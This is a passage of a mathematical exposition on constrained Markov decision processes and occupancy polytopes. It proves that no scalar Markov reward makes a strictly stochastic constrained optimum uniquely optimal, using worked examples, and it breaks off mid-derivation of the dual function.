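# Why no scalar Markov reward makes a strictly stochastic constrained optimum uniquely optimal

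## Constrained decision problems and the set of achievable behaviours

A constrained Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of decision-making under uncertainty in which an agent maximises expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs within set limits. It suits problems where a single score seems too crude. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the example of the software in a self-driving car, which has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. The best policy in a constrained MDP may need to choose actions at random, whereas an unconstrained MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

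Perhaps a suitably chosen reward could make the coin-tossing policy optimal without the constraint, in which case the budget would only be a convenience for the designer. This idea is in line with the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards), which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. Constrained problems are a good place to test a narrow reading of the hypothesis, because the constrained problem and reward maximisation both have exact definitions.

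### The model and its policies

A finite discounted Markov decision process (MDP) has finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent observes the current state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The first state is drawn from a fixed starting distribution $d_0$. A reward received $t$ steps after the start is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor with $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

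The function $r$ is a scalar Markov reward, meaning that it assigns each state-action pair a single number that does not depend on the history or the agent's policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also lets the reward depend on the next state. The expected total depends only on the average of this reward over next states, so one number per state-action pair is enough.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the entire history so far, and it may randomise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, choosing action $a$ in state $s$ with a fixed probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Here, a deterministic policy is a stationary policy that puts probability 1 on one action in each state. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, namely $|A|^{|S|}$.

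The expected return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In a constrained MDP, every state-action pair also carries a cost $c(s,a)$, and the same formula with $c$ in place of $r$ gives the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$. The task is to maximise $J_r(\pi)$ over all policies with $J_c(\pi) \le B$, where $B$ is the budget. (Szepesvári's constraints are lower bounds on extra rewards, which is equivalent after flipping the signs.) There can be several costs, each with its own budget, but the problem this report describes already arises with one.

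### Fast or slow

The following problem is about the smallest in which the trouble appears. An agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and chooses once between fast and slow. Fast gives a reward of 4 in state 1 and a reward of 2 in state 2, with a cost of 1 in either state. Slow has zero reward and zero cost. Because there is only one choice, the discount factor can be 0.

A stationary policy goes fast with probability $p_1$ in state 1 and $p_2$ in state 2. Its expected return is $\tfrac12 \cdot 4p_1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2p_2 = 2p_1 + p_2$, and its expected cost is $(p_1+p_2)/2$. Each stationary policy is a point $(p_1,p_2)$ in the unit square, and the four deterministic policies are the corners.

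| Policy | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Return | Expected cost | Within a budget of 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Fast only in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Fast only in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| Always fast | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | no |

With a budget of 0.7, the constraint is $p_1 + p_2 \le 1.4$. The return is $2p_1 + p_2 = p_1 + (p_1+p_2)$. The first term is at most 1 and the bracket is at most 1.4, so no policy within the budget has a return above 2.4. A return of exactly 2.4 requires both terms to reach their limits, which happens only at $p_1 = 1$, $p_2 = 0.4$. The constrained problem therefore has a unique optimum, in which the agent goes fast in state 2 with probability 0.4. The best deterministic policy within the budget goes fast only in state 1 and has a return of 2. It leaves 0.2 of the budget unused, and no deterministic policy can use the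 remainder, because always going fast in state 2 as well would exceed the budget.

The budget limits the average cost. Under the optimal policy, 70% of runs cost 1 and the other 30% cost 0, for an average of 0.7. The average is also taken over starting states, so the optimal policy depends on the starting distribution. If the agent always started in state 1, the best policy within the same budget would go fast there with probability 0.7, whereas in the example above it always goes fast there. Szepesvári shows this dependence in a two-state example, where the best probability of staying put changes with the share of starts in the left-hand state. In an unconstrained MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy is optimal for all starting distributions at once.

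### Occupancy measures

In this example, return and cost are linear in the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. With several steps they no longer are, because the chance of reaching a later state depends on what the agent did earlier. The return then contains products of probabilities from different states, and averaging two good policies can produce a bad one.

Grand-Clément gives an example of this. From the start, action 1 leads to one middle state and action 2 to another. In the first middle state, action 1 leads to a good final state and action 2 to a bad one. In the second, the actions are reversed. "Always action 1" and "always action 2" both reach the good state every time, but the policy that tosses a fair coin between the two actions in every state reaches the bad one half the time.

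The remedy is to describe a policy by what it brings about. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the vector with one entry for each state-action pair,

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

which gives the discounted expected number of times the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$. Many authors, Szepesvári among them, multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries sum to 1. That rescales everything by the same factor and changes none of the geometry.

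Linearity follows in one line. Exchange the expectation and the sum in the definition of return, collect the terms that belong to each pair, and the result is

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every scalar Markov reward and the same cost under every cost function. The constrained optimum of the fast/slow problem has an occupancy measure of 0.5 for fast in state 1, 0 for slow in state 1, 0.2 for fast in state 2 and 0.3 for slow in state 2. Its return is $4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.2 = 2.4$, as before.

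Which vectors can occur? Total visits to a state $s'$ come from two places: the agent may start there, or it may arrive from somewhere else a step later, with the discount that one step brings. Splitting the sum over $t$ into its first term and the rest turns this into the flow equations, one for each state:

$$\sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = d_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a).$$

Every occupancy measure satisfies these equations and has no negative entries. Summing the equations over all states shows that the entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the vectors that meet these conditions form a bounded region with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. In the fast/slow problem, $\gamma$ is 0 and the equations require only that the two entries for each state add up to one half, so the polytope is a scaled copy of the square of policies.

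### Reading a policy back

So far this shows that every policy gives a point of the polytope. The converse holds too, and later arguments lean on it heavily. Given a point $\mu$ of the polytope, set

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}$$

in every state where the denominator is positive, and choose any action probabilities at all where it is zero. For state 2 of the example this gives $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, the right probability of going fast.

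Following this $\pi$ reproduces $\mu$. Szepesvári's argument for this starts from the occupancy measure of an arbitrary policy, but it also works for any point of the polytope. Substituting $\mu(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\, m(s)$ into the flow equations, where $m(s)$ is the total of $\mu$ over actions in state $s$, gives a system of linear equations for $m$. The system has exactly one solution because $\gamma < 1$. The state totals of $\mu^{\pi}$ solve the same system, so they equal $m$. Multiplying by $\pi(a \mid s)$ then gives $\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = \mu(s,a)$.

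This also means that an agent facing a constrained MDP of this kind does not need memory, though it may need to randomise. A policy that depends on the whole history still has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow equations, and the stationary policy derived from that measure has the same return and the same cost.

In Grand-Clément's five-state problem, averaging the occupancy measures of the two good policies preserves the return, whereas averaging their action probabilities state by state does not. Under the policy recovered from the averaged occupancy measure, the agent tosses a coin at the start and then takes the correct action in whichever middle state it reaches, so it always ends up in the good state.

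### Corners, faces and real randomness

A vertex, or corner, of a polytope is a point of the polytope that does not lie strictly between two others. A face is the set of points in the polytope that maximise some linear function. It can be a single vertex, an edge, a higher-dimensional side or, if the function is zero everywhere, the whole polytope. Since return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, the optimal behaviours under any one reward form a face.

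The vertices of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. To show that every deterministic policy gives a vertex, suppose its measure lies strictly between two other points of the polytope. No entry is negative, so wherever the measure is zero, both of the other points must be zero too. Policies read back from those points would therefore visit no new states and would take the deterministic policy's action in every state they did visit. They would behave identically to it, so both points would equal its measure, which is a contradiction. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this half in much the same way.

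The other half concerns a stationary policy that randomises in some state the agent reaches. This policy is a blend of two others that differ from it only in that state. One always takes a particular action from the mix, and the other never takes that action and keeps the rest of the mix in proportion. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, show that blending two policies that differ in a single state moves the occupancy measure along a straight line. The original policy's occupancy measure therefore lies strictly inside a segment and cannot be a corner. Analogous results for long-run average cost are much older. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, credit the finite case to earlier work and extend it to countably many states.

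Müller and Montúfar show that each face consists of the behaviours that avoid a particular set of state-action pairs. In the fast/slow square, the edge $p_1 = 1$ contains every policy that never goes slow in state 1. The constrained optimum lies on that edge, 0.4 of the way from "fast only in state 1" to "always fast".

A policy is strictly stochastic if its occupancy measure is not a vertex, so that no deterministic policy reproduces that measure. Randomising only in states the agent never reaches does not make a policy strictly stochastic. For example, if the agent always started in state 1, a policy with $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0.4$ would randomise only in state 2, which the agent would never reach, so its behaviour would be that of a deterministic policy.

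*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) removes this slack by assigning a default action to every unreachable state, so that two policies are identical exactly when their frequencies are. Müller and Montúfar instead assume that the agent reaches every state under every policy, which holds whenever each state has a positive chance of being the initial state. The fast/slow problem satisfies that assumption, so its policies and occupancy measures match one to one.

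A policy is uniquely optimal if it is optimal and every other optimal policy has the same occupancy measure. It can therefore be uniquely optimal even if other optimal policies choose different actions in states the agent never visits.

### The linear program, and a price for cost

Solving an MDP therefore means maximising a linear function over a polytope, which is a linear program: maximise $\sum \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$ subject to the flow equations and $\mu \ge 0$. Müller and Montúfar trace this formulation to papers by Manne, De Ghellinck and d'Epenoux in the early 1960s. A budget adds a linear inequality, $\sum \mu(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le B$. Derman and Veinott studied such constraints for long-run average cost in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972).

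The optimal policy randomises because of the extra inequality, which cuts the polytope and can create new corners in the middle of old edges. In the example, the line $p_1 + p_2 = 1.4$ cuts off the "always fast" corner of the square and leaves a pentagon with new corners at $(1, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 1)$. A linear program always has an optimal solution at some corner of its feasible region, and here that corner is $(1, 0.4)$, which is not a corner of the original square. Szepesvári cites a result that a feasible problem with $n$ constraints always has an optimal stationary policy that randomises in at most $n$ states.

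The standard way to fold a budget back into a reward is to charge for cost. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is a price per unit of cost, and the penalised reward is what remains of the original reward after the agent has paid:

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is again a scalar Markov reward, so it is an obvious candidate for replacing the constraint. In the example, going fast is worth $4 - \lambda$ in state 1 and $2 - \lambda$ in state 2, while going slow is still worth 0. The relevant value of $\lambda$ is 2.

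Can any scalar Markov reward, with or without penalties, make a strictly stochastic constrained optimum uniquely optimal? If none can, which assumptions does the impossibility depend on, and how small a change can break the tie between that optimum and competing policies?

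## Proof that the optimal policies under any reward form a face

No scalar Markov reward can make a strictly stochastic policy uniquely optimal. In any finite discounted MDP, the optimal occupancy measures under a given reward form a face of the occupancy polytope, and the corners of that face are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A strictly stochastic policy can be optimal, but only if at least two deterministic policies with different occupancy measures are also optimal. A short geometric argument proves this without using budgets. Dynamic programming, which evaluates an action from the value of the states it leads to, gives another proof and also identifies the actions that tie.

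### The geometric proof

The return is $r\cdot\mu = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)$. The polytope is closed and bounded, so the return has a largest value $M$ on it. The points with return $M$ form a face $F$, by the definition of a face.

Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of vertices. Take an optimal point $\mu$ and write it as $\mu = \sum_i w_i v_i$, where the $v_i$ are vertices and the weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Then

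$$M = r\cdot\mu = \sum_i w_i\,(r\cdot v_i).$$

No vertex has a return above $M$, so the average can equal $M$ only if every $v_i$ has return $M$ and is therefore optimal. Conversely, any weighted average of optimal vertices has return $M$. So $F$ is the set of all weighted averages of the optimal vertices, which is their convex hull.

A version of this step also holds for nearly optimal policies. Let $b$ be the gap in return between the optimal deterministic policies and the best of the others. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* shows that a policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of $M$ puts a total weight of at most $\epsilon/b$ on suboptimal vertices. In the fast/slow problem without its budget, "always fast" returns 3 and the next best deterministic policy returns 2, so $b = 1$. The constrained optimum returns 2.4, which is 0.6 short, so it can put at most 60% of its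 weight on suboptimal vertices. Its occupancy measure reaches this bound, with 40% on "always fast" and 60% on "fast only in state 1".

It remains to prove that every vertex is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. The previous section derived this from the straight line between two policies that differ in one state. Counting equations gives a proof that needs only the flow equations. Let $\mu$ be a point of the polytope with $K$ positive entries, and suppose the agent reaches $N$ states under it. Each of those states has at least one positive entry, so $K \ge N$. Suppose that $K > N$, and look for a vector $d$ that is zero outside the $K$ positive pairs and satisfies

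$$\sum_a d(s',a) = \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\, d(s,a)$$

for every state $s'$. If the agent never reaches $s'$, this equation holds automatically, since none of the $K$ pairs contributes any flow to $s'$. That leaves $N$ equations in $K$ unknowns, all with zero constant term, and because $K > N$ they have a nonzero solution. For a small enough $\epsilon > 0$, both $\mu + \epsilon d$ and $\mu - \epsilon d$ satisfy the flow equations and have no negative entries. They lie in the polytope with $\mu$ halfway between them, so $\mu$ is not a vertex.

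At a vertex, then, $K = N$, so the agent takes exactly one action in each state it reaches. A binding budget adds one equation, so a vertex of the cut polytope can have one more positive entry, which allows the agent to randomise between two actions in one state.

A strictly stochastic policy is by definition not at a vertex, so it is an average of at least two vertices. Any reward that makes the policy optimal also makes those vertices optimal.

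The match between vertices and deterministic policies does not depend on discounting. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves it for long-run average cost, assuming the process settles into a unique long-run distribution under each stationary policy. The proof replaces a policy that randomises in some state with one that picks between two simpler policies at every return to that state and follows its pick until the next return.

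### The nine faces of the fast/slow square

Let slow earn a reward of 0 in both states, and let fast earn $x$ in state 1 and $y$ in state 2. The return is $(x p_1 + y p_2)/2$. The agent can choose $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately, so the signs of $x$ and $y$ determine which policies are optimal.

| Example reward $(x, y)$ | Optimal policies | Face |
|---|---|---|
| $(4, 2)$ | Always fast | Corner $(1,1)$ |
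| $(1, -1)$ | Fast only in state 1 | Corner $(1,0)$ |
| $(-1, 1)$ | Fast only in state 2 | Corner $(0,1)$ |
| $(-1, -1)$ | Always slow | Corner $(0,0)$ |
| $(2, 0)$ | Fast in state 1, anything in state 2 | Edge $p_1 = 1$ |
| $(-1, 0)$ | Slow in state 1, anything in state 2 | Edge $p_1 = 0$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | Anything in state 1, fast in state 2 | Edge $p_2 = 1$ |
| $(0, -1)$ | Anything in state 1, slow in state 2 | Edge $p_2 = 0$ |
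| $(0, 0)$ | Every policy | The whole square |

On a plot of $x$ against $y$, the four open quadrants select the corners, the four half-axes select the edges, and the origin selects the whole square. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) uses the general form of this picture, in which rewards fall into cones according to the face they select. The collection of cones is called the normal fan. A reward can change a lot within one cone without changing what is optimal. For example, going from $(4, 2)$ to $(400, 1)$ leaves "always fast" as the only optimum. But a tiny step across a wall between cones, such as from $(1, 0.01)$ to $(1, -0.01)$, changes the best action in state 2.

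The point $(1, 0.4)$ is optimal only if $y = 0$ and $x \ge 0$. Every other point on the edge $p_1 = 1$ is then optimal too, including "always fast". We will use this fact in the constrained problem.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* proves that if a randomised policy is optimal under a reward, so is any deterministic policy that always picks an action the randomised policy could pick in the same state.

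A deterministic policy, by contrast, always has some reward that makes it uniquely optimal if the designer can set the reward of every state-action pair. This can fail when the designer can set only some rewards, as in a grid world from the same paper where the designer can add reward at only two sites. Always moving right is a deterministic policy, but a random transition sends the agent towards one site or the other with equal probability. This policy is optimal only if the added reward at one site exceeds that at the other by exactly 1, and then policies that head for a single site are also optimal.

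### The dynamic-programming proof

Let $V^*$ be the function on states that solves the Bellman equations

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

Grand-Clément proves that there is exactly one solution. Substituting two different candidates for $V^*$ into the right-hand side gives two new functions whose largest difference is at most $\gamma$ times the old one, so repeated substitution converges to a single answer. $V^*(s)$ is the best return obtainable from $s$, and the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ once and behaving optimally afterwards. Define the shortfall of an action as

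$$\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly for the actions that maximise $Q^*$ in that state.

Now multiply the flow equation for each state by the value $V^*$ of that state and add up the results. The discounted value of the next state is $Q^*(s,a) - r(s,a)$, so after rearrangement the sum becomes

$$\sum_s d_0(s)\, V^*(s) - J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, \Delta(s,a).$$

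The right-hand side cannot be negative, so no policy has a return above $\sum_s d_0(s) V^*(s)$. A deterministic policy that takes a maximising action in every state achieves this bound. A policy is optimal exactly when every term on the right is zero, which means it takes only actions that maximise $Q^*$ in the states it reaches.

This identity is a case of the performance difference lemma, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. Hidajat proves the version for a fixed number of steps, with losses instead of rewards. In the fast/slow problem the discount factor is 0, so $Q^*$ is the immediate reward, and going slow in state 2 has a shortfall of 2. The constrained optimum has an occupancy of 0.3 on that state-action pair, so its reward is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ below the unconstrained maximum of 3.

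Whether a policy is optimal depends on which actions it uses, not on their probabilities. If an optimal policy goes fast in state 2 with probability 0.4, it remains optimal when that probability is changed to 0.9, 0 or 1. More generally, a deterministic policy is optimal if, in each state, it picks one of the actions that some fixed optimal policy takes there with positive probability. This is because it reaches only states that the original policy reaches, and it takes a maximising action in each of them.

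The phrase "in each state it reaches" matters for sets of policies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) states that the optimal policies are the convex hull of the optimal deterministic ones. That holds for policies that are optimal from every starting state, because they must use maximising actions in every state and so can be blended state by state. It can fail for policies that are optimal only from a given start, as Grand-Clément's five-state problem in the previous section shows, which is why the theorem is about occupancy measures.

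### How the two proofs agree

The dynamic-programming proof shows that the optimal occupancy measures are the points of the polytope with $\mu(s,a) = 0$ wherever $\Delta(s,a) > 0$. Müller and Montúfar also describe a face by the state-action pairs that its policies avoid, so both proofs give the same set.

In the square, avoiding one pair gives an edge, and avoiding one pair in each state gives a corner where two edges meet. More generally, every face of a polytope other than the polytope itself is an intersection of facets, which are the faces with one dimension fewer than the polytope. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* uses this fact.

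Conversely, suppose some policy can avoid a given list of forbidden pairs. If the reward is $-1$ for each forbidden pair and 0 for all others, no return is positive, and a policy has return 0 exactly when it never uses a forbidden pair. The optimal policies are therefore those that avoid the list, and they form a face.

The smallest face containing a policy's occupancy measure consists of all behaviours that use only state-action pairs the policy uses. Any reward that makes the policy optimal makes that entire face optimal. The face's dimension is the number of pairs with positive occupancy minus the number of reached states. For the constrained optimum this is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the face is an edge. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies such faces when occupancy measures are general measures rather than finite lists of numbers. In that setting, each measure in the face must also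 have a bounded density relative to the policy's measure, which is automatic in a finite problem.

### Which sets of policies can be the optimal ones

Skalse and Abate (2024) state in Proposition 1 of *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward if and only if there is a function $o$ that assigns each state $s$ a non-empty set of actions $o(s)$, such that the policies in the set are exactly those that use only actions from $o(s)$ in every state $s$.

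Given such a function $o$, assign a reward of 0 to the actions in $o(s)$ and $-1$ to all others. Conversely, given a reward, let $o(s)$ be the set of actions that maximise $Q^*(s,a)$. All optimal policies have the same $Q^*$.

With a fixed starting distribution, the proposition needs the assumption that the agent reaches every state under every policy. In the five-state problem, "always action 1" and "always action 2" are both optimal but their state-by-state mixture is not, so no function $o$ can describe the set of optimal policies. Under the assumption, the proposition also gives the number of faces. Each state has $2^{|A|} - 1$ non-empty sets of actions, so there are $(2^{|A|} - 1)^{|S|}$ possible optimal sets. The fast/slow problem has $3^2 = 9$, which are the nine rows of the table.

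Skalse and Abate mention two tasks that fail the test. One is "always go in the same direction", where going left everywhere and going right everywhere are both acceptable. Any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to go left in some places and right in others. The other is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. With one state and three actions, the polytope is a triangle and uniform play is its centre. The average of three rewards equals the largest only if all three are equal, so any reward that makes uniform play optimal also makes "always rock" optimal, and no reward makes uniform play uniquely optimal.

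A single deterministic policy always passes the test. This is one reason Skalse and Abate consider the choice of an optimal policy too weak a notion of "task" and work mainly with orderings of all policies.

### Two good policies that bring in two bad ones

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask a similar question about a "set of acceptable policies" chosen by a designer. A reward expresses the set if every policy in it is optimal and every other policy is worse. They consider only deterministic policies, so their analysis does not cover a strictly stochastic target.

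Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that take each action in exactly one state, so the task resembles the logical "exclusive or". To make both policies optimal, a reward must make both actions optimal in both states. The two policies that take the same action in both states are then optimal too, although they are not acceptable.

In the fast/slow problem, the corresponding task is to go fast in exactly one state. The two acceptable policies, fast only in state 1 and fast only in state 2, are opposite corners of the square, and the only face that contains both is the whole square. Their returns add up to the same total as the returns of "always fast" and "always slow", because each pair of policies uses fast once and slow once in each state. So if both acceptable policies are optimal, "always fast" and "always slow" must be optimal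 too.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Suppose every deterministic policy is acceptable except "always slow". A reward of 1 for going fast in either state meets this standard, because the three acceptable policies get returns of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and "always slow" gets 0. No reward can make exactly those three optimal, because no face of a square has three corners.

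Random tests suggest that such failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions, and checked each set with a linear program. In nearly all settings, rewards could express only some of the sets. The share that rewards could express was higher under the looser standard and fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

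The face theorem explains much of this. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies and therefore $2^{81} - 1$ (about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$) non-empty sets of them. If the agent reaches every state under every policy, only $7^4 = 2{,}401$ of these sets are the corners of a face. A reward that makes every acceptable policy optimal also makes combinations of their actions optimal, and there are more of these combinations when the policies differ more from each other.

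Abel and colleagues' linear program compares the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any suboptimal policy can become optimal through a series of improvements that each change its action in one state. If the optimum lay outside the acceptable set, such a series starting from an acceptable policy would have to leave the set through the fringe, and the program's constraints rule that out.

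### Reaching a threshold instead of being optimal

A designer could instead require good policies to reach a certain return and bad ones to fall short of it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives exact conditions for when this is possible. The designer supplies finite sets of good and bad policies and chooses one or more reward functions, each with a minimum return. Every good policy must meet all the minimums, and every bad policy must miss at least one.

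Let $P_G$ and $P_B$ be the sets of occupancy measures of the good and the bad policies, and write $\mathrm{conv}$ for the convex hull.

- One reward with one threshold suffices if and only if $\mathrm{conv}(P_G)$ and $\mathrm{conv}(P_B)$ have no point in common.
- Some number of rewards with thresholds suffices if and only if $\mathrm{conv}(P_G)$ contains no point of $P_B$. The designer then never needs more rewards than there are bad policies.

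Both conditions follow from how a threshold on a return divides the space of occupancy measures with a hyperplane. With one reward, a single hyperplane must separate all the good points from all the bad ones. With several rewards, the designer can use a separate hyperplane to exclude each bad point. If all the policies are deterministic and no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one, several thresholds always suffice, because each policy's occupancy measure is a vertex, and a vertex never lies in the convex hull of other points.

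Miura applies this to the exclusive-or task with a discount factor of 0.9. The first reward is 1 each time the agent takes action 2, and its return must be at least 2. The second is $-1$ each time, and its return must be at least $-8$. The discounted number of times the agent takes action 2 must therefore lie between 2 and 8. Always taking action 2 gives 10 and never taking it gives 0, so both unwanted policies fail, while the two acceptable ones fall within the limits.

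The policies that are optimal under a reward lie where a flat surface touches the polytope from outside, and it touches only a face. A threshold on return can instead cut through the interior at any height. If a reward makes all the good policies optimal and none of the bad ones, then setting the threshold at the maximum return separates them. The converse fails because a policy can clear a threshold without being optimal, as in the example where everything but "always slow" is acceptable. Miura's conditions also leave out the other half of a constrained MDP, which is maximising a reward within the limits.

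A single threshold is still too weak for a strictly stochastic policy. Suppose the only good policy is $(1, 0.4)$ in the fast/slow square and the bad policies are the four corners. The good policy lies in the convex hull of the corners, so no single reward and threshold can accept it and reject all four. Two thresholds can separate them if one requires the agent to go fast in state 2 with probability at least 0.2 and the other caps that probability at 0.6. Every corner fails because its probability is 0 or 1, though many other randomised policies also pass.

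## Proof that the constrained optimum is tied with policies that break the constraint

A reward that makes a randomised optimum optimal also makes some deterministic policies optimal. The following theorem shows that at least one of these policies exceeds the budget, so an agent maximising this reward may break the constraint rather than just earn less of the original reward.

**Theorem.** Suppose the unique optimum of a finite constrained MDP is strictly stochastic. Then every scalar Markov reward that makes this optimum optimal without the constraints also makes at least one constraint-breaking deterministic policy optimal.

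### The proof

Let $\mu^*$ be the occupancy measure of the constrained optimum, and let $G$ be the smallest face of the occupancy polytope that contains $\mu^*$. Since $\mu^*$ is not a vertex, $G$ has at least two vertices.

The optimum is a mixture of all the vertices of $G$, each with a positive weight. To see this, let $\bar v$ be the plain average of the vertices. Because $\mu^*$ lies on no smaller face, the line from $\bar v$ through $\mu^*$ continues a little further inside $G$, to some point $u$. So $\mu^*$ is a mixture of $u$ and $\bar v$ with some weight on $\bar v$, and $\bar v$ contains every vertex. Write the result as

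$$\mu^* = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i > 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Return is linear, so $r\cdot\mu^* = \sum_i w_i\,(r\cdot v_i)$, where $r$ is the original reward. Suppose every $v_i$ met all the constraints. None could then have a higher return than $\mu^*$, the best policy within the constraints. An average can equal an upper limit only if every term equals it, so each $v_i$ would have the same return as $\mu^*$. Each would then be a constrained optimum different from $\mu^*$, which contradicts uniqueness. At least one $v_i$ therefore breaks a constraint.

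By the face theorem, any scalar Markov reward that makes $\mu^*$ optimal also makes all of $G$ optimal, including the vertex that breaks a constraint.

The vertex that breaks the constraint depends only on $G$ and the constraints, so the same deterministic policy ties with the constrained optimum under every reward that makes the constrained optimum optimal among all policies.

### One budget and several

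With a single budget $B$, the cost of $\mu^*$ is a weighted average of the vertices' costs and is at most $B$. One vertex has a cost above $B$, so another must have a cost strictly below $B$.

$G$ is then an edge, with one end over the budget and the other under it. If $G$ had two or more dimensions, it would contain a line segment through $\mu^*$ along which the cost stays the same. The agent could move a little in either direction without raising the cost. Its return would rise in one direction or stay constant in both, so $\mu^*$ would not be the unique optimum. The same reasoning along the edge shows that the cost of $\mu^*$ equals the budget.

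In the fast/slow problem with a budget of 0.7, the edge is $p_1 = 1$:

| Policy | Weight | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast only in state 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Constrained optimum (the mixture) | | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The tied policy that breaks the constraint is therefore "always fast", which overspends by 0.3.

With several constraints, every tied deterministic policy may break one of them. Suppose the budget in the example is replaced by two rules, that the agent must go fast in state 2 with probability at least 0.2 and at most 0.4. The optimum is still $(1, 0.4)$. "Always fast" breaks the upper limit, and "fast only in state 1" breaks the lower one.

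### A check with discounting

The fast/slow problem has only one step, but *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) works out a multi-step example, Szepesvári's two-state problem with a discount factor of $\tfrac14$. In the left state, the agent can move right, which earns a reward of 1 and a "utility" of $-1$, or stay, which earns 0 of both. Once in the right state, it remains there and earns a reward of 1 and a utility of 1 at every step. The constraint is that the expected discounted utility must not be negative. If the agent starts on the left with probability $\tfrac79$ and on the right otherwise, the unique optimum is to move right with probability $\tfrac12$ at each step in the left state.

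The two deterministic policies lie on either side of the constraint:

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always move right | $4/3$ | $-2/9$ |
| Always stay left | $8/27$ | $8/27$ |
| Fair coin | $8/9$ | $0$ |

The fair coin is an unequal mixture of the other two rows, with weight $\tfrac47$ on moving and $\tfrac37$ on staying. These weights agree with a formula in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008). In that formula, the weight on a policy that always takes action $a$ in a state equals the randomised policy's occupancy of that state-action pair, divided by the total visits to the state when the agent always takes $a$ there.

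Under the fair coin, the agent makes $\tfrac89$ discounted visits to the left state and moves right on half of them, so the occupancy of moving right is $\tfrac49$. An agent that always moves right makes $\tfrac79$ discounted visits, so its policy gets weight $\tfrac49 \div \tfrac79 = \tfrac47$. Moving right reduces visits to the left state, so this policy needs more than half the weight to supply half the actions taken there.

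A tie also arises here if the agent maximises reward plus twice the utility. Moving right then earns $-1$ at once and 3 at every later step. The later steps are worth $\tfrac14 \cdot 3/(1-\tfrac14) = 1$, so the total is 0, the same as for staying. The fair coin is therefore optimal, but so is "always move right", which breaks the constraint.

### A reward that makes the optimum one of several

Such a reward exists in every finite constrained MDP with a feasible policy. To find it, define the dual function, which is the best value of the penalised problem with the constant $\lambda B$ added back:

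$$g(\lambda) = \max_{\mu}\,\big[\, r\cdot\mu + \lambda\,(B - c\cdot\mu)\,\big], \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

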